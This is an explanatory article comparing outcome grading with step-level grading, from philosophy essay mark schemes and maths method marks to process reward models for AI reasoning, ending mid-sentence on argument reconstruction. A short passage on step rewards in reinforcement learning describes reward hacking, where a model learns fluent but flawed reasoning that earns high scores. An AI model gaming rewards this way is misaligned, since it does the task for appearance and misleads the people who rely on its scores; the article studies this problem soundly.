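# Grading reasoning steps versus final conclusions in long-form argumentative answers

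## What is being graded when an essay argues for a contested conclusion?

A grader can judge a piece of reasoning by its conclusion or by its steps. Mathematics teachers commonly do both, giving marks for correct working even when the final answer is wrong. AI developers use the same idea in process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. Philosophy essays also proceed by steps, but their conclusions are often *contested*, meaning that informed people disagree about them and no accepted method settles the matter. A grader therefore has no answer key to check these conclusions against.

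Philosophy teachers usually respond to this difficulty by saying that they grade the argument, not the position. This leaves open what grading an argument involves, and whether a grader who thinks the position is false can do it in the same way as one who thinks it is true.

### The basic terms

Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 correctly subtracts 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, but then divides by 3 incorrectly and writes x = 4. *Outcome grading* scores an answer only by whether its final result or conclusion is right, so she gets no marks. *Step-level grading* scores each premise or inference separately and then combines the scores, so she gets a mark for the subtraction but not for the division. That mark is *partial credit*, a mark for a correct part of an answer that is not correct as a whole. A *rubric* is a written statement of what earns marks, in this case perhaps "one mark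 for reaching 3x = 15, one mark for x = 5".

A *premise* is a claim that an argument relies on without deriving it, such as "all birds can fly". An *inference* is a move from some claims to a further one, such as from "all birds can fly" and "penguins are birds" to "penguins can fly". This argument is *valid* because its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. A *sound* argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, so this one is not sound, because some birds cannot fly. An example of a sound argument is "Every multiple of four is even, twelve is a multiple of four, so twelve is even".

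The penguin argument reaches a false conclusion through a valid inference. An argument can also reach a true conclusion through an invalid one. "Some birds cannot fly, penguins are birds, so penguins cannot fly" has true premises and a true conclusion, but the same reasoning would show that sparrows cannot fly. An outcome grader would fail the first argument and pass the second, even though only the first has a valid inference.

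### Why there is no answer key

Outcome grading requires a grader who knows the right outcome, but philosophers do not agree on the answers to many philosophical questions. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, about 23 per cent of those invited, on 100 questions. One question was about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one holding a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. About 31 per cent favoured taking one box, 39 per cent favoured taking both, and the remaining 30 per cent or so gave some other answer.

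Ethics divides the profession in much the same way. Thirty-seven per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Deontology, on which duties limit what we may do even for the sake of good results, drew 32 per cent, and consequentialism, on which only results count, drew 31 per cent. Respondents could choose more than one theory. When asked about eating animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances, 48 per cent said both were permissible, 26 per cent accepted animal products but not meat, and 18 per cent accepted neither.

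A teacher who graded essays on these questions by their conclusions would have to pick a side first, and her choice would then matter more than anything the students wrote. Adopting the majority view would not solve the problem. Newcomb's problem has no majority answer among philosophers at large, but 73 per cent of the 48 respondents who specialise in decision theory, the field to which it belongs, would take both boxes. An answer key based on the specialists' view would fail every student who argued for one box. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer their results as a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. These disagreements have also persisted. Among philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points, although this is a net figure and individuals may have moved in opposite directions.

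Philosophers agree much more on some questions. Nearly 80 per cent accept that there is an external world and reject scepticism about it, and 75 per cent hold that capital punishment is impermissible. Even on these questions, outcome grading would work poorly. Many philosophical questions have two or three possible answers, so a student who guesses has a good chance of picking the favoured one, and a one-line assertion of it would score the same as ten pages of careful defence.

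Philosophy answers are hard to grade when the conclusion is contested, but some philosophy questions have answers that examiners can check. One exam paper for English sixth-formers includes both kinds. AQA's *A-level Philosophy 7172/1 Paper 1 Epistemology and moral philosophy Mark scheme* (2024) allots three marks to a statement of A. J. Ayer's verification principle, the view that a sentence has literal meaning only if it is analytic (roughly, a matter of definition) or open to checking by experience. Examiners can compare a candidate's answer with what Ayer wrote. They have no comparable source for the 25-mark question that ends the paper, "Can utilitarianism be successfully defended?"

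### Marking the argument

AQA lists three kinds of conclusion that candidates might reach on that question: that utilitarianism can be defended, that it cannot, or that only some forms of it can. Any of them can earn full marks. Of the 25 marks, 5 are for understanding and 20 are for evaluating arguments. An answer in the top band, 21 to 25, should have a clear conclusion with precise supporting arguments, objections in their strongest form, and reasoned judgements about how much weight each argument deserves.

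University teachers say they follow the same convention. The philosopher Jim Pryor, in *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper*, tells his students, "We do not judge your paper by whether we agree with its conclusion." He grades on how well the student understands the issues, how good the arguments are, and how clear and well organised the writing is. He adds that he and his fellow graders may disagree about the correct conclusion but "will have no trouble agreeing" on how well a student has argued for it. This is a prediction, and evidence is needed to show whether teachers live up to it. Millgram (2024), in *Writing Your Philosophy Paper*, states the rule more bluntly, "You will be graded on the argument", and advises students to find an argument first and shape their topic around it.

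The convention also applies outside philosophy departments. The GRE, an admissions test for graduate, business and law schools, includes an essay on a topic of general interest. In *Analyze an Issue Task*, ETS, the organisation behind the test, tells candidates that for its raters "there is no correct position to take". The raters judge how skilfully the candidate develops a case. *Analyzing an Issue Task Scoring Guide*, a copy of the criteria from the American educational non-profit Amideast, says an essay scoring 6, the top score, has a clear and insightful position, compelling reasons or persuasive examples, and logically connected ideas.

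A rubric from one American university philosophy course comes closer to grading the parts of an argument, and none of its 100 points depend on whether the philosopher under discussion was right. Half the points go to things like grammar, citations, the opening paragraph and the definition of terms. Another 25 go to the student's reconstruction of a philosopher's argument, including any unstated premises needed for the conclusion to follow. The last 25 go to an objection. To earn all 25, the student must state whether the objection attacks the validity of an inference or the truth of a premise. The objection must also be valid or at least inductively strong, meaning that its premises make its conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

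All these schemes drop the conclusion as a criterion, but that does not make them step-level grading. Most ask for a *holistic* judgement, a single score for the whole essay. AQA tells its examiners to read the entire answer, choose the band that fits best, start from the middle mark of that band, and then move up or down by comparing the answer with a sample script that the lead examiner has already marked. They are to look at overall quality and "not look to pick holes in small and specific parts of the answer". ETS's *Understand Scores* describes GRE marking similarly. Essays are scored for overall quality on a six-point holistic scale, and e-rater, a computer program that identifies essay features related to writing proficiency, gives an additional score.

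The alternative to a holistic rubric is an *analytic* one, which scores each quality separately. GMAC, which runs the GMAT admissions test for business schools, commissioned the testing organisation ACT to convert a holistic rubric for essays analysing an argument into an analytic one with four scored domains, to find out whether the change would give users of the test more information. Such scores are still not step scores, because a quality like organisation belongs to the whole essay, whereas a step is a single claim or inference. The university course rubric is also analytic, but it has only one box for a student's explanation of how the claims follow from one another, so a grader who finds four good inferences and one bad one records a general impression instead of five scores.

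Holistic marking is sensible because an experienced examiner can give a slip in a side remark its proper weight, so that it doesn't sink a good essay. But a single overall mark doesn't show why an essay lost marks. An essay defending utilitarianism that scores 14 out of 25 may have lost marks because an inference failed, or because the examiner felt the defence was not robust. That feeling is hard to separate from the examiner's opinion of utilitarianism. Even when the criteria no longer mention the conclusion, they still contain words such as "robustly", "compelling" and "good", and a grader has to decide how plausible the premises are to apply them.

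### An example essay and two graders

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries have a duty to give far more than they do to relieve famine. He compared them to someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond. A student essay built on his argument might have the following steps.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food and medicine are bad.
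2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. By donating we can do that.
4. So we ought to donate.
5. So whoever does not donate is as blameworthy as someone who lets a child drown.

The claim that we ought to donate (4) follows from the three premises above it if we read premise 3 naturally, to mean that donating itself prevents something bad at no comparable cost. Premise 2 is a rule about what we ought to do when a certain condition holds, and premises 1 and 3 together imply that the condition holds. Anyone who rejects the duty to donate must therefore reject at least one of the premises.

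Most of the philosophical dispute is over premise 2. Premise 3 is also disputed, but largely on factual grounds, such as whether aid reaches the people who need it. Critics object that premise 2 asks too much. After one donation another is usually possible, and the principle keeps applying until the next gift would mean sacrificing something of comparable moral importance. A well-off person may have to give away a great deal before reaching that point. AQA expects candidates to raise the same objection against utilitarianism, with examples of people who must give most of their money to strangers. It also lists replies, including that the demands are high but not absurd, that they will shrink as the world becomes more equal, and that they look excessive now only because people have not been meeting them. Another objection it lists is that strict impartiality leaves no room for special duties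 to friends and family. For premise 2, the question is then whether such ties count as something of comparable moral importance, and competent philosophers disagree.

The last step fails for a different reason. The claim that we ought to donate is not about blame, let alone about how the blame for one omission compares with the blame for another. Two people can fail in the same duty and deserve very different degrees of blame, for example because only one of them saw the victim or knew exactly what to do. To reach line 5, the writer would need a further premise, perhaps that failures to prevent equal harms at equal sacrifice are always equally blameworthy, and the essay does not contain one. Pryor warns students that whoever writes "P. Thus Q." is claiming that P is a good reason to accept Q, and that graders will complain if it is not. That complaint applies even if line 5 is true, since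 a reader who is convinced that non-donors are as bad as the person at the pond can still see that the essay has not shown it.

Suppose two equally trained graders mark the essay. One accepts its conclusions, both the duty to donate and the comparison with the drowning child. The other rejects both because she thinks premise 2 is false. If they graded by outcome, the first would give full marks and the second none, and the whole difference would come from their views. An *agreement effect* is a difference in score that comes from the grader sharing rather than rejecting the essay's conclusion. The convention of marking the argument is meant to remove it. Should these two graders give the essay the same marks?

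It seems that the two graders should agree on the inferences. The rejecting grader ought to give full credit for the step from the premises to the duty to donate, since it is valid even if she rejects the conclusion. The accepting grader ought to withhold credit for the step to equal blame, even though he likes its conclusion. Agreeing on premise 2 is harder. If its mark is for truth, two honest and careful graders will give different marks, and their disagreement about the conclusion will affect the total through their marks for the premise. They have a better chance of agreeing if the mark is for how well the writer supports the premise. Pryor's advice is consistent with this. He tells students to start from assumptions that their opponents share, and warns that a paper which merely rejects a philosopher's assumption will get a mediocre grade, even though the student may well be right.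 By that standard, neither grader should give a bare assertion of premise 2 more credit than a bare denial. But once the writer offers reasons for the premise, each grader must decide how good they are, and the rejecting grader has presumably already considered similar reasons and found them unconvincing.

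## How do steps earn credit in mathematics, and what has that shown?

Mathematics examiners rarely face the problem that premise 2 causes for the two graders of the donation essay, because they agree before the exam how many marks each step is worth, and the question supplies the facts that candidates may use. AI developers had similar advantages when they began training models to grade steps. Their experiments provide the best evidence so far of what grading steps adds to checking the final answer, and of how it goes wrong.

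### Marks for working

British exam boards' mark schemes for school mathematics papers use mostly two types of mark. A *method mark* (M) is for choosing a suitable method and trying to apply it. An *accuracy mark* (A) is for a correct result, and a candidate can normally earn it only along with the method mark it depends on. A right number from a visibly wrong method therefore scores nothing. Many schemes also allow *follow-through marks* (ft) for a step that is correct given an earlier mistake.

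Suppose a question asks for y when x = 10 on the straight line through (2, 5) and (6, 17). The gradient is (17 − 5)/(6 − 2) = 12/4 = 3, so the line is y = 3x − 1 and the answer is 29. One candidate sets up the gradient correctly but writes 12/4 = 4. Her later working is all correct for a gradient of 4 and gives y = 37. The table shows her marks under a typical six-mark scheme, where M1 is a method mark earned and A0 an accuracy mark lost. The last column applies a harsher rule from AI research, which counts every step after the first error as wrong.

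| Line of working | Examiner's mark | Label under the harsher rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gradient = (17 − 5)/(6 − 2) = 12/4 | M1 | correct |
| 2. 12/4 = 4 | A0 | incorrect |
| 3. y − 5 = 4(x − 2) | M1 | incorrect |
| 4. y = 4x − 3 | A1 ft | incorrect |
| 5. When x = 10, y = 4 × 10 − 3 | M1 | incorrect |
| 6. y = 37 | A0 | incorrect |

She scores 4 out of 6, where an outcome grader would give her nothing. Line 4 earns its mark only because the scheme allows follow-through there, and line 6 earns none because the scheme reserves the final mark for 29. Schemes differ on where they allow follow-through, and examiners usually refuse it when the slip has made the rest of the question easier. To award a follow-through mark, an examiner has to work out what the equation would be if the gradient were 4, which he can do even though he knows it is 3.

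The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, gives credit for a correct step according to how far it advances the proof, whereas school exams can give marks for any correct stage of a standard method. Each of the six IMO problems carries seven marks, and students must prove their answers. A complete proof earns 7, one with a small, easily repaired gap usually earns 5 or 6, and one that makes real progress without solving the problem usually earns 1 to 3. The marking scheme for each problem lists the advances worth credit, and a page of correct algebra that achieves none of them scores 0. The leaders of each national team then go through their students' scripts with the host country's coordinators until the two sides agree on a mark.

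### Outcome and process reward models

A *reward model* is a neural network that takes a problem and an attempted solution and returns a score. Developers use the scores to pick the best of many attempts, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes solutions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives one score to a complete solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained theirs in the usual way. A language model writes many solutions to problems with known answers, a program checks each final answer, and the ORM learns to predict from the text whether a solution will pass. Unlike an outcome grader, a trained ORM has no answer key, so it has to estimate whether the answer is right, and a bad step can count as evidence that it isn't. But its training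 data shares a weakness of outcome grading, because a solution with invalid reasoning passes if its final answer is right, as when a student cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

A *process reward model* (PRM) reads the problem and the first step and estimates the probability that the step is correct. It then does the same for the second step with the first in view, and so on to the end. In symbols, the score of step i is

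r_i = R(p, s_1, …, s_(i−1), s_i)

where p is the problem and the s's are the steps. Given the candidate's working on the straight line, a good PRM would return a high score for line 1 and a low one for line 2.

Before steps can be graded, someone must decide where each one begins and ends. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put each step on a new line. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes other approaches, which merge neighbouring steps or place the breaks according to the model's confidence.

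### Where step labels come from

To train a PRM, developers need a large number of steps labelled as correct or incorrect, and the most direct way to get these labels is from people. Lightman and colleagues hired labellers to mark each step in solutions from a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step had to be correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and to make progress towards the solution. A neutral step met the first three conditions but did not make progress. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

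The labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem, but not a model solution, which might have biased them towards one route. The researchers accepted only people whose labels matched theirs at least 75 per cent of the time on 30 test questions. They mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, so each of these must have contained a mistake that the PRM had missed. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step in each solution, so PRM800K contains almost no evidence about follow-through.

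Human labels are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, replaced the labellers with sampling. Starting from the end of step i, a language model writes N continuations, or *rollouts*, each of which ends in a final answer. If a* is the known correct answer, the step gets one of two labels:

soft label = (number of the N continuations that end in a*) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation ends in a*, otherwise 0

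In the straight-line problem with N = 8, seven continuations from line 1 might reach 29 and one might slip, which gives a soft label of 0.875. From line 2, where the gradient has mistakenly become 4, seven might carry the mistake forward to 37 while one corrects the gradient and reaches 29. Line 2 then gets a soft label of 0.125 but a hard label of 1, the same as for a correct step.

The example shows that rollouts measure how likely a particular model is to succeed from a given point, not whether the step is correct. Liu, Xu and colleagues' survey distinguishes PRMs that learn a step's value, meaning its expected contribution to the final answer, from those that learn its correctness. The two can differ because a strong model may recover from a false step, while a weak one may fail to finish a hard problem after several correct steps. Rollouts also need a*, because they count only how often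 the model reaches the right answer. OmegaPRM, a later method, reduces the computation by using binary search to find the first error in a solution, but it still needs the answer key. Rollouts therefore can't score steps on a question with no accepted answer, such as whether we ought to donate.

A third source of step scores is a model that criticises each step in words before scoring it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls these models generative PRMs. The model reads the problem and the solution so far, writes an assessment of the latest step, and then gives a verdict. In many versions, the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the step scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The model does not need an answer key when grading, though developers often train it on steps that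 people or programs have labelled. A reader can also see from the criticism why a step lost credit.

More recently, researchers have taken labels from proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs mechanically. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, had language models write proofs that paired each sentence of ordinary mathematics with a line of code for the proof assistant Lean. Lean then checked the code line by line. Sentences before the first failing line were labelled "correct", while the sentence paired with that line and all later ones were labelled "incorrect", which is the harsher rule in the table above. A second model call then separated mathematical errors from faults that were only in the code. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps and no human labelling.

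Lean checks code exactly, but the labels can still be wrong because the code can fail when the mathematics is fine. In a blind audit before the final filtering, a language model disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled "correct", but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled "incorrect". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the types of failure that came mostly from the code. Even in the two largest remaining types, the audit judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. These figures are rough because the auditor was also a language model, but they suggest that translating prose into formal steps introduces errors, even in mathematics.

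### Combining the step scores

An examiner adds up the marks for each step, but PRM developers usually don't, because they want a single score that reflects whether the entire solution is right. Lightman and colleagues estimate the probability that every step is correct by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps. Math-Shepherd uses the lowest step score instead.

How the step scores are combined makes a large difference. Suppose a solution has six steps and a PRM gives each a probability of 0.95. The product is about 0.74 and the minimum is 0.95. If one step drops to 0.10, the product falls to 0.08 and the minimum to 0.10, but the average is still 0.81. An average therefore works like partial credit and can give a broken solution a high score. A product penalizes long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.95 each give 0.36 even though no single step looks doubtful.

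The LeanPRM verifiers label each step and give a separate verdict on the proof as a whole. During training, a verifier that reads a proof with an error in it earns

0.7 × (share of correct steps it labels correct) × (share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect) + 0.3 if its overall verdict is right

Because of the multiplication, a verifier can't score well by giving every step the same label. On the straight-line problem, the harsher rule counts line 1 as correct and lines 2 to 6 as incorrect. A verifier that agreed with the examiner, faulting only lines 2 and 6, would catch two of the five "incorrect" lines and score 0.7 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58. One that rejected lines 2 to 6 would score 1.0. Training of this kind therefore teaches a model to withhold follow-through credit. The usual scoring of PRMBench, a test set for PRMs, is closer to the examiner's practice, since it counts only the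 erroneous steps as incorrect. The choice of rule may not matter to someone checking whether a proof holds up, but it matters a great deal to a teacher who wants to know what a student can do.

### The early comparisons

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. They trained one model on final answers alone and another to imitate worked solutions. Both gave wrong final answers on between 22 and 24 per cent of problems, so grading answers alone would have rated them about equally. But when people checked the working behind the right answers, they found mistakes in about 20 per cent of the answer-trained model's solutions and 11 per cent of those from the model trained to imitate worked solutions.

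Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder problems and many more step labels. They took 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions, and had a model write 1,860 solutions to each. Each reward model picked the solution it scored highest, and a program checked that solution's final answer. The PRM's choices were right on 78.2 per cent of problems and the ORM's on 72.4 per cent. The most common answer, chosen without a reward model, was right on 69.6 per cent.

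The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the gap might have come from the data rather than the type of label. To test this, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels still did better than outcome labels at every size of dataset. Outcome labels from the large PRM, which could reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning, worked better than those based only on checking the final answer. The large PRM also outperformed the ORM on more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 72.9 per cent right against 63.8.

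Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato and colleagues found no difference in final answers because of scale. In Lightman and colleagues' data, a small amount of step labelling performed about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling, and the advantage of step labels appeared as their number grew. This explanation is plausible, though the studies also differed in their models and in how hard the problems were. The 78.2 per cent is the share of chosen solutions with right final answers, so it shows that step labels carry useful information about answers, but not how often the PRM was right about a step.

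*ProcessBench* (2024), by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, measured how often solutions with right answers contain wrong steps. It has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level, and human experts marked the first wrong step in each or recorded that there was none. Among solutions with right answers, errors appeared in only a few per cent for grade-school problems but about half for the hardest group, so grading by the final answer gets less reliable as the mathematics gets harder.

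The PRMs of the time did poorly on this test. According to the summary in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), they mostly failed to generalise to problems harder than those they had trained on, and general language models did better when prompted to criticise a solution step by step. That ranking is now out of date. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small model on PRM800K to write out its reasoning before labelling steps, and it scored 83.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 79.8 to 84.9 for four current commercial models. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on those without, so a model cannot score highly by accepting every solution.

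### Grading whole proofs

A proof has no final number to check, so it is a harder test of step grading and more like an essay. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built IMO-Bench, a set of Olympiad-style tests that includes proof problems. Its automatic grader is a language model that receives the proof along with the problem, a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across a group of AI systems, the grader's average score for each system correlated with the human markers' average at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. These correlations are high, but they compare averages, so a grader that is too generous to one proof and too harsh on the next can still rank the systems correctly.

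IMO-Bench also includes IMO-GradingBench, a set of about a thousand proofs with human grades. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked models whether each proof was fully correct and compared the verdicts with the human grades. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on correct and flawed proofs, so guessing gives about 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 80.7, Claude Opus 5 81.8, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 85.4. Their verdicts therefore still differ from the human grades on roughly one proof in six.

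They have more trouble with individual steps. On PRMBench, the same four models found the first wrong step in only 47 to 49 per cent of cases. On LeanPRM-Bench, which has 200 proofs with labels from Lean, they labelled every step correctly in 72 to 80 per cent of proofs. The tests contain different material, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. In one round of testing, all four models got the same 26 LeanPRM-Bench proofs wrong. The models may share a blind spot, or some of the labels may be faulty. The audit of the Lean labels makes the second explanation plausible.

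A grader can also reach the right score for the wrong reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find faults in proofs and score them 0, 0.5 or 1, using proofs that human experts had scored. The model could give a bad proof the right score while citing faults that were not there, so they added a second model to check whether the cited faults were real. After training with this check, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The quality rating came from the checking model, so it is weaker evidence than a human rating would be.

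Skill at solving problems does not seem to be enough to make a model a good grader. In the LeanPRM experiments, training a small model only to get final answers right raised its success on final-answer problems from 30.0 to 47.5 per cent, but its accuracy at labelling steps on LeanPRM-Bench barely changed, from 48.2 to 48.3. The same base model reached 60.3 after training on human step labels and 74.7 after training on labels from Lean, though the test proofs came from the same source as the Lean training data. On IMO-GradingBench, whose proofs came from a different source, the gap was smaller, with 57.0 for human labels and 66.4 for Lean labels.

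### Too much credit for wrong steps

PRMs tend to give steps too much credit. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared how well five models recognise correct and incorrect steps.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
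| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

Four of the five models accept correct steps far more reliably than they reject incorrect ones. GenPRM-7B errs the other way, rejecting almost half of the correct steps. These are mostly small or older models, so the figures provide little evidence about the commercial models of 2026.

Agrawal and colleagues trace the generosity partly to the training data. A solution with ten steps and one mistake is wrong as a whole, but nine of its steps are right. In PRM800K, 73.1 per cent of the steps are correct, although only 14.2 per cent of the solutions are. Standard training treats each step as a separate prediction, and a model that labelled every step correct would be right about most of them. Models trained this way give high scores to steps that sound plausible.

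Accepting bad work does more damage than rejecting good work when the aim is to pick one solution from many. A grader that turns down some good solutions can make up for it by looking at more of them. A grader that accepts bad ones cannot. Suppose a share p of all solutions is correct, and the grader accepts every correct solution along with a share α of the wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues show that, however many solutions it sees, its chance of picking a correct one approaches

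p / (p + (1 − p)α)

and this is below 1 whenever α is above 0. The small verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on PRM800K illustrates the problem. It accepted about 79 per cent of the IMO-GradingBench proofs, when human markers had passed only about 30 per cent. Even if all the good proofs were among those it accepted, they would make up only 38 per cent of them. Given 16 proofs to choose from, it picked a correct one 33.2 per cent of the time, barely better than the 32.4 per cent of a random choice. The verifier trained on Lean labels managed 35.9 per cent, which is an improvement but not a large one.

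Agrawal and colleagues' remedy is to train a PRM on pairs, so that it learns to score a right step above a wrong one at the same point in a solution. On PRMBench this reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3 to 47.1 per cent. That is a large reduction, but a PRM that accepts nearly half of all wrong steps is still not a reliable marker.

### Step scores as training rewards

Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude in their survey that PRMs are often better than ORMs at choosing between finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. There, a model trains against the scores repeatedly, which amplifies any flaw in them. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a PRM is itself a learned model, so its scores may be biased or badly calibrated. Training can then push a model towards text that scores well without being well reasoned, which researchers call *reward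 hacking*.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that bonuses for good steps in wrong solutions can distort training and favour fluent but incorrect reasoning. Giving the candidate with the wrong gradient 4 marks out of 6 is harmless, but if a model could collect 4 out of 6 every time for tidy working that never reached 29, training would encourage it to keep producing such working. The proposed method therefore centres the step bonuses of wrong solutions around their average, so that the bonuses only rank wrong solutions against one another and a correct final answer remains the main source of reward.

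The most discouraging result comes from *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), in which Liu, Dhole and colleagues tried to train models to draw a conclusion only when the premises imply it and to say so when they don't. The problems seemed ideal for step grading because each question contained every premise and the researchers had built it around a known derivation. In one set, the model had to work out the prices of restaurant dishes from a chain of comparisons. The other set used chains of if-then statements. In half of the problems, the researchers had broken the chain so that no conclusion followed.

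They tried many ways of rewarding steps, splitting the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit markers, and rewarding steps separately from the answer or blending the two. The step scores came from a language model acting as judge, from rules that matched intermediate values, or from measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these designs helped any of the three small models on either set of problems. A reward that seemed sensible for the price problems was also quite different from one that suited the if-then problems. Training did improve when they included a complete correct derivation among the model's own attempts, or when they started with easier problems.

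This result has limits. The only account of the failed designs is a short appendix without figures, so readers cannot tell how badly the designs failed. The largest model had three billion parameters. The result also concerns whether step scores help train a reasoner, not whether the scores are accurate.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), by contrast, reports evidence that step rewards can work for deduction. Its experiment on logical reasoning tasks varied how much of the reward depended on matching the expected steps and how much on the final answer. Performance on deductive tasks improved most when the steps carried 80 per cent of the weight. Performance on abductive tasks, which ask for the best explanation of some facts, fell below its starting level when the steps carried no weight, but a weight of 20 per cent was enough to prevent this. The two studies used different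 tasks and training methods, and neither shows which of these explains their different results.

### What the grading relied on

Mathematics has suited step grading because graders agree on the rules of inference and the premises, and in most cases they can check the result.

A program such as Lean can grade mathematics only because mathematicians agree on the rules, and the same agreement lets an examiner say that y = 4x − 3 is right for a gradient of 4. Mathematicians can still differ over whether the writer needed to justify a step they all accept as true. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas a true step can fail under the Lean labels for lack of support. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give this as one reason why their verifier scored 8.1 points lower on ProcessBench than the one trained on PRM800K, though the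 ProcessBench problems also resemble those in PRM800K.

The premises cause even less trouble, because nobody can dispute them. A question may give two points on a line, and a theorem comes with its assumptions. A grader can therefore focus entirely on whether the steps follow.

Step grading in mathematics relies on a checkable result in several ways. Rollout labels depend on it entirely. Lightman and colleagues used it to choose which solutions to label, gave it to the labellers, and used it to measure the PRM's performance. Reinforcement learning methods use it to keep step rewards under control. According to Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, reinforcement learning has brought its large gains in mathematics and code, where a program can check the outcome, and reliable rewards are harder to obtain for open-ended tasks.

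The work on proofs shows that graders can do without a final answer if they have a substitute, such as a reference solution, a set of human grades or a formal checker. All of these depend on shared rules and premises. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on PRMs has concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. When models look up documents as they reason, the premises need checking too, so a grader must judge both whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it. Even that would not be enough for the essay on donating, because no retrieved passage could settle its second premise.

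## What has to change before step grading can be applied to a philosophical essay?

Before scoring the steps in a philosophical essay, a grader must decide what they are. The donation essay has appeared so far as numbered lines, but a student would write it in paragraphs, and the central one might read: "You would not let a child drown to save your shoes. Yet people who could save a life for the price of a pair of shoes do nothing. We ought to give, and those who keep their money are no better than a man who walks past the pond."

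### Finding the steps

*Argument reconstruction* means rewriting a text as numbered premises, inferences and a conclusion, and adding any unstated premises. Two graders could reconstruct the student's paragraph differently. One might treat the drowning child as evidence for a general principle, premise 2 of the numbered version, and derive the duty to donate from that. The other might find only an analogy: donating is a duty because it resembles rescuing the child. The objection that premise 2 is too demanding damages the argument from principle, but the analogy doesn't specify how much we must give in total. The analogy is more vulnerable to the objection that the child is close by and nobody else can help. The graders could therefore deduct marks for different faults without disagreeing about ethics.

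Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson also found that a text can be reconstructed in more than one way when they built a language model for analysing arguments. The model, described in *DeepA2* (2021), reconstructs a text through chains of smaller tasks, and different chains can produce different reconstructions. They suggest studying how much the reconstructions vary to learn how uncertain the model is and how far the task lacks a single right answer.

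People disagree about how to analyse even very short arguments. In *Beyond Recognising Entailment* (Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan, 2024), annotators rewrote arguments from the debating website Kialo, each with one claim and one reason. The annotators attended a two-hour seminar and practised until they agreed closely with an expert, but their agreement drifted as they worked, and the researchers dropped one annotator's labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the remaining three reached 0.58 on the form of the argument, 0.50 on whether the link between reason and claim was valid, and 0.25 on the type of argument. An essay has many more sentences to fit together, so graders who reconstruct it separately will probably differ more.

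Software could at least give every grader the same list of steps. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts an argument's premises and conclusion and translates them into formal logic. A program called a solver then checks whether the argument is valid, meaning that the premises imply the conclusion. A model also judges whether the draft is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises, and the cycle repeats until a draft passes. The system's reconstructions were always valid, compared with 39 to 81 per cent of those from models that were only prompted. But a valid reconstruction can still misrepresent the text. When a judge model compared reconstructions for faithfulness, the best prompted model beat the system in 49 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, so the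 system was hardly more faithful.

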